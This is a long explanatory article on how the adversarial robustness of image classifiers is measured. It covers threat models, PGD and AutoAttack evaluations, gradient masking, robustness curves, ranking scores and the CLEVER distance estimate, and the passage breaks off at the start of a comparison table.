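# Measuring Neural Network Robustness with a Single Number

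## What a single robustness number is and what it is for

Adversarial robustness is a neural network's ability to keep giving the right output when someone slightly alters its input to make it fail. It is usually tested on image classifiers, which are networks that name what a picture shows. Researchers have proposed many ways to measure robustness, and some have looked for a single number that would summarize it for each network. Khachaturov and Mullins (2024) wrote in *Complexity Matters* that such a measure had "so far been elusive". In their account, the simplest candidate is the number of trainable parameters (the values that training adjusts), which earlier work had already found insufficient to explain robustness.

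### Adversarial examples and threat models

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial example" for an input changed slightly and deliberately to make a network get it wrong. They had expected networks to tolerate small changes, since a small change cannot turn a picture of one object into a picture of another. But they could alter a network's prediction almost at will with changes people cannot see. The altered pictures often fooled other networks too, even ones with a different number of layers or different training data.

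*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known case. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers worked out whether raising or lowering each value in the picture would increase the network's loss, the error score that training reduces. They then moved every value by 0.007 in that direction, which corresponds to the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet labelled the new picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though the two pictures look the same to a person.

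Goodfellow and colleagues argue that tiny changes can fool a network because their effects add up across many inputs. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights w. If an attacker may change each input by at most ε, the sum grows most when each input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The sum then grows by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of a weight and n is the number of inputs. A colour picture 224 pixels on a side has 150,528 values, so even with ε = 0.007 the sum grows by more than 1,000m. Real networks are not linear, but this explanation requires only that they behave roughly linearly near the input. Theorists are still studying the phenomenon. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) starts from the same definition of an adversarial example, an input very close to a natural one for which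 the network gives a different and wrong output.

Whether a network holds up depends on what the attacker may do, so every measurement needs a threat model: a statement of what the attacker knows and which changes the attacker may make. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), in *RobustBench*, set up a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. They assume a white-box attacker, who knows the network completely, and they allow any change δ whose size stays within a perturbation budget ε:

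$$\Delta_p = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\}$$

The letter p specifies how to measure the size of a change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size is the largest change to any single value. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is the straight-line length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the leaderboard uses ε = 8/255 for ℓ∞ and ε = 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, it uses ε = 4/255 for ℓ∞.

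These budgets permit very different attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Shifting all of them by 8/255, or about 0.031, just fits the ℓ∞ budget, but the change has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Changing a single value by 0.4 fits the ℓ2 budget but is more than twelve times the ℓ∞ budget. A robustness figure therefore can't be compared with others unless its norm and budget are stated.

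The budget must also be small enough that the right answer stays the same after the change. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point to an earlier claim of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. An attacker who may shift each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture the same uniform grey, so no classifier can tell the pictures apart. The claim had stood only because it was tested with a weak attack. Croce and colleagues note that, even with a sensible budget, resistance to small changes of this kind is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, since an attacker might rotate a picture or shift its colours instead.

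### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the generalization gap

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under every allowed change, so one successful change out of infinitely many makes an input count as a failure. Computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general. In practice, researchers run a named attack and count the inputs that the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound, because the attack may have missed a change that would have worked.

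Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 45.8% under twenty steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that raises the loss in small steps while staying within the budget. Under the one-step attack from the gibbon example, the same network scored 56.1%. The ten-point difference comes from the attacks, so anyone who compared this network's 56.1% under the one-step attack with another network's 50% under PGD could easily choose the less robust network.

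Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives relative robust accuracy, about 52% for this network. Khachaturov and Mullins use it because their networks differ in clean accuracy and they want to measure how much performance each one loses. Using it instead of robust accuracy can reverse a ranking. An imaginary second network with 80% clean accuracy and 44% robust accuracy would give fewer right answers under attack than the first, but its relative robust accuracy would be higher, at 55%.

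The robust generalization gap is robust accuracy on the training data minus robust accuracy on the test data. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 and found gaps from 0 to 70 percentage points. Some withstood a ten-step PGD attack on every training image, but the best of these reached only 65% robust accuracy on test images. The cause is robust overfitting. As training goes on, the loss on adversarial examples keeps falling for the training data but eventually starts to rise for the test data (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021, *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*).

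A network that fails on every attacked picture, in both training and testing, has a gap of zero, so a small gap does not by itself mean that a network is robust. A measure that predicts the gap may therefore be a poor guide to robust accuracy, and Kim and colleagues found measures that tracked one better than the other. Much of the large-scale evidence on candidate measures concerns the gap, so it may not show how well they predict robust accuracy.

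### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss on the data small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the loss small after an attacker has done the worst the threat model permits. Mądry and colleagues posed it as a minimum over a maximum. For N training pictures and an ℓ∞ budget, it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ L_i(\theta,\delta_i)$$

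Here θ stands for the network's parameters, δᵢ for the attacker's change to picture i, ε for the perturbation budget, and Lᵢ for the loss on the changed picture, measured against its correct label. The inner maximum is the attack, which holds the parameters fixed and finds the change to each picture that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss on these worst cases.

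Training alternates between attacking the network and updating it. For each batch of training pictures, the procedure runs an attack against the current network, replaces the pictures with the attacked versions, and takes an ordinary training step on those. Each step changes the network slightly, so the next batch needs new adversarial examples. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps per batch. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, guarantees that a training step at the exact worst case reduces the outer objective if the function is smooth. Neither condition strictly holds for these networks, because the attack finds only an approximate worst case and common network components are not smooth everywhere. Even so, the adversarial loss fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

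The quality of the result depends on the inner search. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained a network on an equal mix of clean and one-step adversarial loss. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, its error on one-step adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that with large budgets, networks trained this way had adapted only to the narrow set of examples that the one-step attack produces and were not robust to PGD.

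The value of the whole formula, the adversarial loss, is also a candidate for the single number, because when it is close to zero, hardly any allowed change can fool the network. But it has both of the problems described earlier. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, and a low value on training data may not carry over to new data.

### Direct measures and proxy measures

Direct measures of robustness are obtained by attacking the network and recording the result. One is robust accuracy under a named attack. Another is the size of the smallest change to an input that changes the network's answer. This is the distance from the input to the decision boundary, the surface that separates one class from another.

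A proxy measure is a number computed from a model as a substitute for its robust accuracy, using an attack in only part of the calculation or not at all. Parameter count can be computed from the network's design alone. Computing effective dimensionality, a soft count of the parameter directions in which the loss curves noticeably, requires a trained network and some data. Other proxies describe the slope of the loss (how fast it changes as the input changes) or its flatness (how little it changes as the parameters change). Some proxies do involve attacks. Kim and colleagues used PGD to compute boundary thickness, which is related to the distance to the decision boundary, and they calculated many of their other measures twice, on clean images and on attacked ones.

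A stand-in for attacking the network is useful partly because attacks can take a lot of computation. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that serves as the standard test of image classifiers, took so much that Kim and colleagues relied mainly on ten-step PGD for their 1,344 networks. An attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to robustness and make a weak network look strong. Finally, robust accuracy doesn't show which property of the network produced it, which someone designing a new training method would like to know.

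### Three uses and what each demands

Khachaturov and Mullins name three purposes for a single robustness measure: selecting models, developing adversarial training methods and anticipating trends. These purposes have different requirements, so a number can be good for one and useless for another.

A robustness number used for model selection has to rank models correctly. Someone choosing which of five trained networks to ship wants to know which is the most robust, and the size of the number does not matter as long as the order is right. The order must hold even when the models differ in architecture, training method and data all at once, as real candidates do. Kim and colleagues found enough ranking failures to advise caution with a claim common in the field's papers, that model A is better than model B because it has the better value on some measure.

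A measure can guide training only if changing it also changes robustness. Correlation is not enough, because a training method can change the measure without changing robustness. Khachaturov and Mullins found that adversarially trained networks had lower effective dimensionality and higher robustness than ordinary ones. Lower dimensionality may make networks more robust, or adversarial training may produce both effects, in which case lowering dimensionality another way would not improve robustness. They say their results do not establish a direct causal relationship. To test for one, researchers would have to change effective dimensionality deliberately, hold the rest of the training as constant as possible, and then attack the network.

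*Position* (2025) examines measures of ordinary generalization, which is how well a network's performance carries over to new data when no attacker is involved. The paper starts from the observation that modest changes in network size, optimizer or stopping rule barely affect generalization. Many of the proposed measures are fragile under such changes. If a measure changes when performance does not, it is hard to tell whether it reflects a cause of that performance. The same doubt applies to robustness measures, many of which researchers borrowed from work on ordinary generalization.

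A relation is useful for forecasting only if it holds for models other than those it was fitted on. A trend fitted to small networks is useful mainly for predicting how large ones behave, but Khachaturov and Mullins lacked the computing resources to test larger networks and leave open whether their trend continues. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, state a similar requirement for ordinary generalization. They argue that a predictive measure must keep its relation to error across a range of conditions, and that a good average can hide conditions in which the relation fails. None of the 24 measures they examined kept that relation in every condition.

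Forecasting robustness means predicting how robust a network will be, as well as how it ranks against others, before it is trained. A developer knows a planned network's parameter count at that stage but can measure its robust accuracy and effective dimensionality only after training. To forecast robustness from effective dimensionality, the developer would therefore have to forecast effective dimensionality first.

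### Scoring a ranking with Kendall's τ

The usual score for ranking is Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. It is the share of all model pairs that the measure and the robustness figure put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

Suppose four networks have robust accuracies of 40%, 45%, 50% and 55%, and a measure gives them the values 1, 3, 2 and 4. The measure ranks five of the six pairs correctly and reverses the middle two networks, so τ = 5/6 − 1/6, or about 0.67.

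If there are no ties, the two shares add up to one, and the share of correctly ordered pairs is

$$\frac{1+\tau}{2}$$

A τ of 0.61 thus means that the measure orders about 80% of pairs correctly, while a τ of 0.02 means about 51%, compared with 50% for random guessing. This conversion doesn't hold when there are ties, which are common for parameter count because all networks of the same design and size have the same number of parameters.

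A negative τ can be as informative as a positive one. Among Kim and colleagues' networks, the average loss on attacked training pictures had a τ of −0.78 with the robust generalization gap, so in about 89% of pairs, the network with the lower loss had the larger gap.

The value of τ depends on both the measure and the pool of models. Kim and colleagues computed path norm, which summarizes the size of a network's weights along the paths from input to output, for two pools of CIFAR-10 networks. Among networks they had trained themselves, τ between path norm and the gap was 0.35, meaning the two ordered about 68% of pairs the same way. Among networks from the RobustBench collection, which differ far more in design and training, τ was 0.02.

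The mix of models in a pool also affects τ, because τ counts every pair equally, however far apart the two models are in robustness. For example, a large pool might be half ordinary networks with almost no robustness and half adversarially trained ones. A measure that separates the two halves perfectly but orders the networks within each half at random would get all the mixed pairs right, which are about half of the total, and about half of the remaining pairs. It would then order about 75% of pairs correctly and have a τ of about 0.5, even though it couldn't help anyone choose between two adversarially trained networks.

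## Measuring robust accuracy under attack

To measure robust accuracy, researchers fix a norm and a budget, attack every test picture within that budget, and report the share that the network still classifies correctly. Pictures that the network gets wrong without any attack also count as failures, because the budget allows a picture to be left unchanged. A weak attack can miss changes that would fool the network, which makes the reported figure too high.

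### Projected gradient descent

PGD builds an adversarial example by repeating one small step. In the form that Mądry and colleagues use for an ℓ∞ budget, the step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here xᵗ is the picture after t steps, y is its correct label, L is the loss, θ is the set of network parameters and α is the step size. The gradient ∇ₓL measures how fast the loss would change as each value in the picture increased. PGD keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every value by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any value outside the budget back to the budget's edge.

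PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget. For example, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, a value of 100 on the 0–255 scale might start at 103. If its gradient stays positive, it moves to 105, 107 and then 108, because 109 would exceed the budget. The other 3,071 values of a CIFAR-10 picture change at the same time, and any of them can reverse direction if its gradient changes sign. A tester may also run the attack from several random starting points and count the picture as a failure if any run succeeds.

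More steps and more starts make the attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 50.0% accurate under seven steps and 45.8% accurate under twenty. Their MNIST network, at a budget of 0.3, was 93.2% accurate under 40 steps from one start and 89.3% accurate under 100 steps from each of 20 starts.

Mądry and colleagues also checked whether a much longer search would find a far higher loss, running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test pictures. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own network but badly for many others.

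### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss. The tester has to choose the step size, and this choice strongly affects the result. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers, shrinks towards zero when the network puts nearly all its probability on the right class.

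A network can trigger this second failure without being any more robust. Multiplying all its class scores by 1,000 leaves the highest-scoring class the same for every picture, so robust accuracy cannot change. But the probabilities move so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. In Croce and Hein's tests, one CIFAR-10 network kept 79.67% accuracy under an improved PGD that used cross-entropy, but 40.22% under their full set of attacks. Dividing its class scores by a constant made ordinary PGD's estimate of robust accuracy far more accurate.

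The full set is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with settings that nobody has to tune:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** is PGD with an automatic step size. It begins with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points during 100 steps. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best picture so far.
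- **APGD with the difference-of-logits-ratio loss** replaces cross-entropy with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. AutoAttack aims this attack at nine wrong classes in turn.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer, and succeeds if that change fits the budget.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 per picture, and looks only at the scores that come out.

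The basic form of the replacement loss is

$$\text{loss} = \frac{s_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{right}}}{s_{\text{first}} - s_{\text{third}}}$$

The numerator is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class, so it becomes positive once the attack has worked. The denominator is the highest score minus the third highest. Multiplying every score by 1,000 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 1,000, so the loss stays the same.

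A picture counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The combination is stronger than any single attack because different attacks succeed on different pictures. For one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 69.62%, 29.73%, 29.10% and 66.77% under the individual attacks and 26.93% under all four together. For RobustBench, Croce and colleagues save time by running the attacks in sequence, each only on the pictures that the earlier attacks failed to change the network's answer on.

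Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 networks from recent defence papers. In all but one case it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' published CIFAR-10 network fell three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

### Upper bounds and gradient masking

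Robust accuracy under an attack is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. The true value is NP-hard to compute even for a single-layer network with an ℓp budget, so no known method computes it efficiently in general. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving that no allowed change can fool the network on a given picture. Croce and colleagues leave certified figures off their leaderboard because these figures are often far below the true value, especially for networks whose training did not include certification.

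Comparing upper bounds on robust accuracy is safe only if they are about equally tight. A CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues had a reported robust accuracy of 55.0%, eight points above the 47.04% reported for Mądry and colleagues' network. Under AutoAttack it scored 43.48%, half a point below Mądry and colleagues' network under the same attack. Both reported figures were valid upper bounds, but they ranked the two networks in the wrong order.

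AutoAttack can also overestimate robust accuracy. It cut another network's figure from a reported 52.4% to 18.50%, but Square Attack did much better on that network than the gradient-based attacks, which is suspicious. Croce and colleagues reran Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one, which lowered the figure to 7.40%.

An attack can underestimate robust accuracy only by breaking the rules, such as the limit on how much it may change an input. The results of an attack that does so don't provide a valid bound on robust accuracy. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) corrected an earlier version of its results because a bug had produced changes ten times larger than the limit.

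The most common reason for a loose bound is gradient masking, in which a network lacks gradients that are useful for finding adversarial examples. The adversarial examples are still there. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence can cause this, and an attack on each:

- A defence may process the picture with an operation that has no usable derivative. The attacker runs the operation as normal but computes the gradient as if a smooth approximation stood in its place.
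- If a defence makes random choices when it classifies, one gradient reflects only one draw. The attacker averages gradients over many draws.
- Some defences feed the output of one network evaluation into the next many times over, and the gradient vanishes or explodes along the way. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables that avoid the long chain.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, whose designers claimed they could withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. Their new attacks broke six of these seven completely and the other partially.

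They also listed five warning signs that should be impossible when a gradient attack works properly: one-step attacks beat many-step attacks, attacks without access to the network beat attacks with full access, random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, a larger budget does not produce more successes, and the attack fails on some pictures even when it may change them completely. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of machine learning in voting, reports a recent case of the last sign. With a budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the whole picture, one network still scored 16% under a many-step gradient attack.

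A network that shows none of these five signs may still mask its gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) objects that researchers had begun to treat the signs as a sufficient test. New defences continue to fail in this way. Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined one that combines a network's internal results at several noisy resolutions. Attacks adapted to this defence lowered its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 62% to 11%.

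RobustBench deals with the problem partly by excluding networks whose gradients are generally zero, networks that make random choices, and networks that solve an optimization problem each time they classify a picture, because no standard attack is reliable on them. For the rest, AutoAttack gives a warning when its result looks doubtful, and the leaderboard shows any lower figure that an outside attack achieves. This makes the figures more comparable with each other but leaves some kinds of defence unranked.

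### Robustness at one budget and across budgets

Even a tight estimate of robust accuracy applies to only one perturbation budget, and the ranking of two models can change with the budget. Suppose we test two models on 100 pictures each. Model A still classifies 60 pictures correctly under any change of up to 4/255, but only 25 under any change of up to 8/255. Model B classifies 50 correctly at 4/255 and 35 at 8/255, so it is less robust than model A at the smaller budget but more robust at the larger one.

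Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found such reversals among small CIFAR-10 networks. Converted from error rates to accuracy, their results for three training methods were:

| Budget (ℓ∞) | Adversarial training | Robust-loss training | Margin training for several norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 62% | 57% | 46% |
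| 4/255 | 32% | 43% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 8% | 27% | 9% |

Of the three methods, adversarial training ranked first at 1/255 and last at 8/255. At 8/255 it trailed margin training by only one point, which could be due to rounding, but it trailed robust-loss training by 19 points, which rounding can't explain.

Risse and colleagues recommend reporting a robustness curve, an idea from Göpfert and Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*. The curve plots robust error against every budget ε:

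$$R(\varepsilon) = P\left(\exists\, x' :\ d(x,x') \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and }\ f(x') \ne y\right)$$

The adversarial error rate at attack budget ε is the probability that some picture x′ within distance ε of a test picture x makes the classifier f give an answer other than the correct label y. Plotted against ε, the curve starts at the ordinary error rate when ε = 0 and never falls as ε grows. If one model's curve lies below another's at every budget, that model is more robust at every budget. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the budget.

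Testing at a few budgets instead of one does not fully solve the problem. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite, non-overlapping sets of budgets, there are data and two classifiers such that one is more accurate under attack at every budget in the first set and the other at every budget in the second. They constructed the data for this proof, so it does not show how often real curves cross, though several did in their CIFAR-10 experiments. Of 22 robustness papers they surveyed from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported a single budget.

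Computing a curve takes a lot of computation because the tester needs the smallest successful change for each picture. These changes still come from attacks, which can miss adversarial examples, so the measured error curve lies on or below the true one. The user must also decide which part of the curve matters, and that depends on the data. The two most similar MNIST digits from different classes differ by 0.88 in ℓ∞ distance, while some pairs of different traffic signs in a German collection differ by only 0.07. A budget of 0.3 is reasonable for the digits but would let an attacker turn some signs into others.

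### Combining several kinds of attack

A curve covers all budgets for one norm, but a real attacker might shift colours or bend the picture slightly. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, 180 attacks in all. The types include changes limited in ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ size, colour changes, small shifts of pixel positions and elastic distortions.

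Raw accuracies under such different attacks are hard to combine, since 30% may be excellent against one attack and poor against another. Dai and colleagues therefore divide a model's accuracy under each attack P by a reference accuracy, acc\*(P), which is meant to be the best that any model could reach. They approximate it with a small network, ResNet-18, trained specifically against that attack. They then take either the average or the minimum of these ratios:

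$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}} = 100 \cdot \underset{P}{\mathrm{mean}}\ \frac{\mathrm{acc}(P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}, \qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}} = 100 \cdot \min_{P}\ \frac{\mathrm{acc}(P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}$$

A model that scores 40% where the reference is 50%, and 10% where the reference is 40%, has ratios of 0.80 and 0.25. Its average score is 52.5 and its worst-case score is 25.

Different models had the best average score, 67.76, and the best worst-case score, 3.30. For every model, at least one attack reduced accuracy below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. As a single model was trained for longer, its average score generally rose while its worst-case score fell, because of the elastic distortions.

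Averaging accuracy over a list of attacks gives the expected accuracy against an attacker who picks from the list at random. High accuracy against one attack can then offset very low accuracy against another, and the choice of attacks implicitly determines how much each kind counts. Three of the nine attack types limit the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ size of the perturbation, and the model with the best average was trained on exactly those three. Adding two more kinds of spatial distortion to the list could change which model ranks first, even if the models stayed the same.

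The minimum shows how each model does against an attacker who knows its weakest point, which is closer to what security requires. But it depends on a single attack for each model, and adding attacks to the list can lower it but never raise it. The minimum also does little to separate models when each has at least one attack that almost always defeats it. The top three models scored 3.30, 3.04 and 2.47.

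Within a single threat model, there is no good reason to average accuracy over attacks. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 8/255 will use whichever method works, so a weak method's failures are irrelevant. Croce and colleagues list averaging over attacks among the flaws of an earlier benchmark, and AutoAttack takes the worst case for each image. Dai and colleagues' minimum is more lenient because it uses the one attack that most reduces accuracy over the whole test set. If different attacks fool a model on different images, the model scores higher on this measure than it would against an attacker who could use all of them.

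### Dividing by clean accuracy

Relative robust accuracy is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, so a network can score higher than another even though it is less accurate both with and without an attack. For example, a network with 95% clean accuracy and 47.5% robust accuracy scores 0.50, while one with 70% clean accuracy and 42% robust accuracy scores 0.60.

This also happens with real models. Under AutoAttack, Mądry and colleagues' network has 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy, a ratio of 0.505. Pang and colleagues' network is lower on both, at 80.89% and 43.48%, but its ratio is higher, at 0.538.

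The ratio is the share of correctly classified pictures that stay correct under attack, so it ignores pictures that the network gets wrong even without an attack. Ranking networks by this ratio can penalize an improvement. If the 70% network learned to classify another 10% of the pictures correctly, but only when nobody attacked them, its ratio would fall from 0.60 to 0.525 although it had got no worse on any picture.

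### Weighing clean against robust accuracy

Making a network more robust usually lowers its clean accuracy, and papers on new defences seldom show by how much. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculates this loss for all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench rankings. It compares each model's clean accuracy with that of ordinary networks, including the best one on record for the dataset and one of the same or a similar design. The figures below are averages, with gaps in percentage points.

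| Dataset and budget | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary network | Gap to similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.01 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.71 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.47 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.88 | −8.52 |

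CIFAR-100 is a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. The gap to the best ordinary network overstates how much accuracy adversarial training loses, since that network may also have a better design or more training data. The last column is a fairer but still rough estimate. For 94 models, Bunzel could not find an ordinary accuracy for the exact design, so he used a related design. With only exact matches, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 13.96 points, averaged over ten models. He also took the ordinary accuracies from published sources instead of training the networks himself, so the gaps still include differences in training recipe. The newest models in his data date from 2024.

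Bunzel recommends plotting models by clean and robust accuracy so that readers can judge the trade-off themselves. He does not merge the accuracy gap and robust accuracy into one score, such as a weighted average, because he argues that any such number hides information. The gap measures only the drawback of robustness, while robust accuracy measures the benefit. A business might accept a two-point loss of clean accuracy in exchange for robustness, but a ten-point loss might make the model unusable.

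He is right that a pair of numbers holds more information than any score computed from it, and the pair is enough when one model is better on both. In other cases, someone who has to pick a model must still decide how much clean accuracy a point of robust accuracy is worth. One way to state that decision is to estimate q, the share of inputs that an attacker will have altered. The expected accuracy is then

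$$(1-q)\cdot \text{clean accuracy} + q\cdot \text{robust accuracy}$$

On Bunzel's ImageNet averages, adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean pictures by 8.52 points and raises it on attacked ones by 46.69 points, assuming an ordinary network gets every attacked picture wrong. It therefore raises overall accuracy when q, the share of pictures attacked, exceeds 8.52/(8.52 + 46.69), or about 15%. The threshold is about 35% on CIFAR-100 and about 4% on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget.

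In practice q is hard to estimate, partly because attackers are more likely to try when they expect to succeed. A mistake under attack may also do more harm than an ordinary one, which would justify a weight well above the actual share of attacked inputs. A spam filter and a photo album would therefore need different weights, so a benchmark has good reason to publish both accuracies and let users choose the weight. Ranking models by only one of the accuracies still implies a value of q, which is 1 for robust accuracy and 0 for clean accuracy.

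## Measuring distance to the decision boundary

The distance from a picture to the decision boundary is the size of the smallest change that alters the network's answer. Unlike robust accuracy, it doesn't depend on a budget that the tester chooses. No known method computes this distance exactly for large networks, but a successful attack gives an upper bound, and a proof that no change below a certain size alters the answer gives a lower bound.

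A test set of 10,000 pictures has 10,000 such distances, and a single number has to summarize them. If three pictures lie at distances 1, 1 and 10 from network A's boundary, and at distances 3, 3 and 3 from network B's, then network A has the larger average, 4 against 3. But a change of size 2 can fool network A on two pictures and network B on none. Network A's average is higher only because one picture lies very far from its boundary.

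### Adversarial frequency and severity

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, use two numbers instead of one average. They write ρ(x) for the ℓ∞ distance from picture x to the nearest input that the network classifies differently, and they ignore distances above a threshold ε:

$$\phi(\varepsilon) = P\left(\rho(x)\le\varepsilon\right), \qquad \mu(\varepsilon) = E\left[\rho(x)\mid\rho(x)\le\varepsilon\right]$$

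The adversarial frequency φ is the share of pictures with an adversarial example within distance ε. The adversarial severity μ is the average distance from those pictures to their nearest adversarial example, so a smaller μ is worse. Frequency is close to the error rate under attack, except that it compares the network's answer on the altered picture with its answer on the original, not with the correct label. A network that labels every picture a cat therefore has a frequency of zero.

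Bastani and colleagues estimate ρ by relying on the piecewise linearity of common networks. The space of pictures divides into regions, and within each region the class scores are linear functions of the pixels. Finding the nearest adversarial example inside one region is therefore a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. The method searches only the region around the original picture and considers only the class with the second-highest score. It can miss closer adversarial examples elsewhere, so it overestimates the distance and underestimates the frequency.

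The linear program's estimates were still much better than those of an older attack by Szegedy and colleagues. On LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, with ε set to 20 of 255 brightness levels, the older attack gave a frequency of 1.32% and the linear program gave 7.15%. Bastani and colleagues then trained LeNet further on the older attack's adversarial examples. The older attack's estimate fell to 0.99%, but the linear program's fell only to 6.97%. Further training on the linear program's examples lowered its estimate to 5.03%.

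That last network also shows a weakness of severity. Its μ fell from 12.4 to 11.7 levels, which counts as worse, although fewer pictures had a nearby adversarial example. μ can fall without any picture moving closer to the boundary. If three pictures lie at distances 5, 15 and 18, μ is 12.7. If training moves the last two beyond 20, they drop out of the average and μ falls to 5. Severity is therefore hard to interpret unless the two networks have similar frequencies, and Bastani and colleagues suggest using it to compare such networks. It was informative on a larger CIFAR-10 network, where more training lowered the frequency only from 61.5% to 59.6% but raised the average distance from 2.82 to 3.88 levels.

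### CLEVER

Both of these statistics rely on finding adversarial examples. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a score that does without them, called CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness). It estimates a lower bound on the distance from two quantities, the network's lead for its chosen class and the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink:

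$$\text{distance} \ \ge\ \min_{j\ne c}\ \frac{s_c(x)-s_j(x)}{L_j}$$

Here c is the class the network chose, s_c and s_j are the scores of classes c and j, and L_j is the local Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope of s_c − s_j anywhere near the picture. If the chosen class leads by 6 and the lead can shrink by at most 2 per unit of change to the picture, the boundary is at least 3 units away.

The lead is easy to read off, but the steepest slope is hard to find because nobody can check every point near a picture with thousands of pixels. Weng and colleagues draw random points within a radius of 5 around the picture, in 500 batches of 1,024, and compute the gradient at each. They keep the largest gradient from each batch and fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 values. According to extreme value theory, if the distribution of the maximum of many random draws converges, it converges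 to one of three families, and the reverse Weibull is the one with a finite upper end. They use that upper end as the estimate of L_j. The score for a network is the average over a set of test pictures.

CLEVER computes a distance from a trained network, its gradients and some images. It takes a lot of computing. One batch took 5.0 seconds for ResNet-50 on a single graphics card, so 500 batches would take about 42 minutes for one image and one target class. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave a score similar to that from 500.

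They compared CLEVER with an attack by Carlini and Wagner that looks for the smallest successful change. These are the average ℓ2 distances on ImageNet when the attack aims at a randomly chosen wrong class:

| Network | Distance found by the attack | CLEVER |
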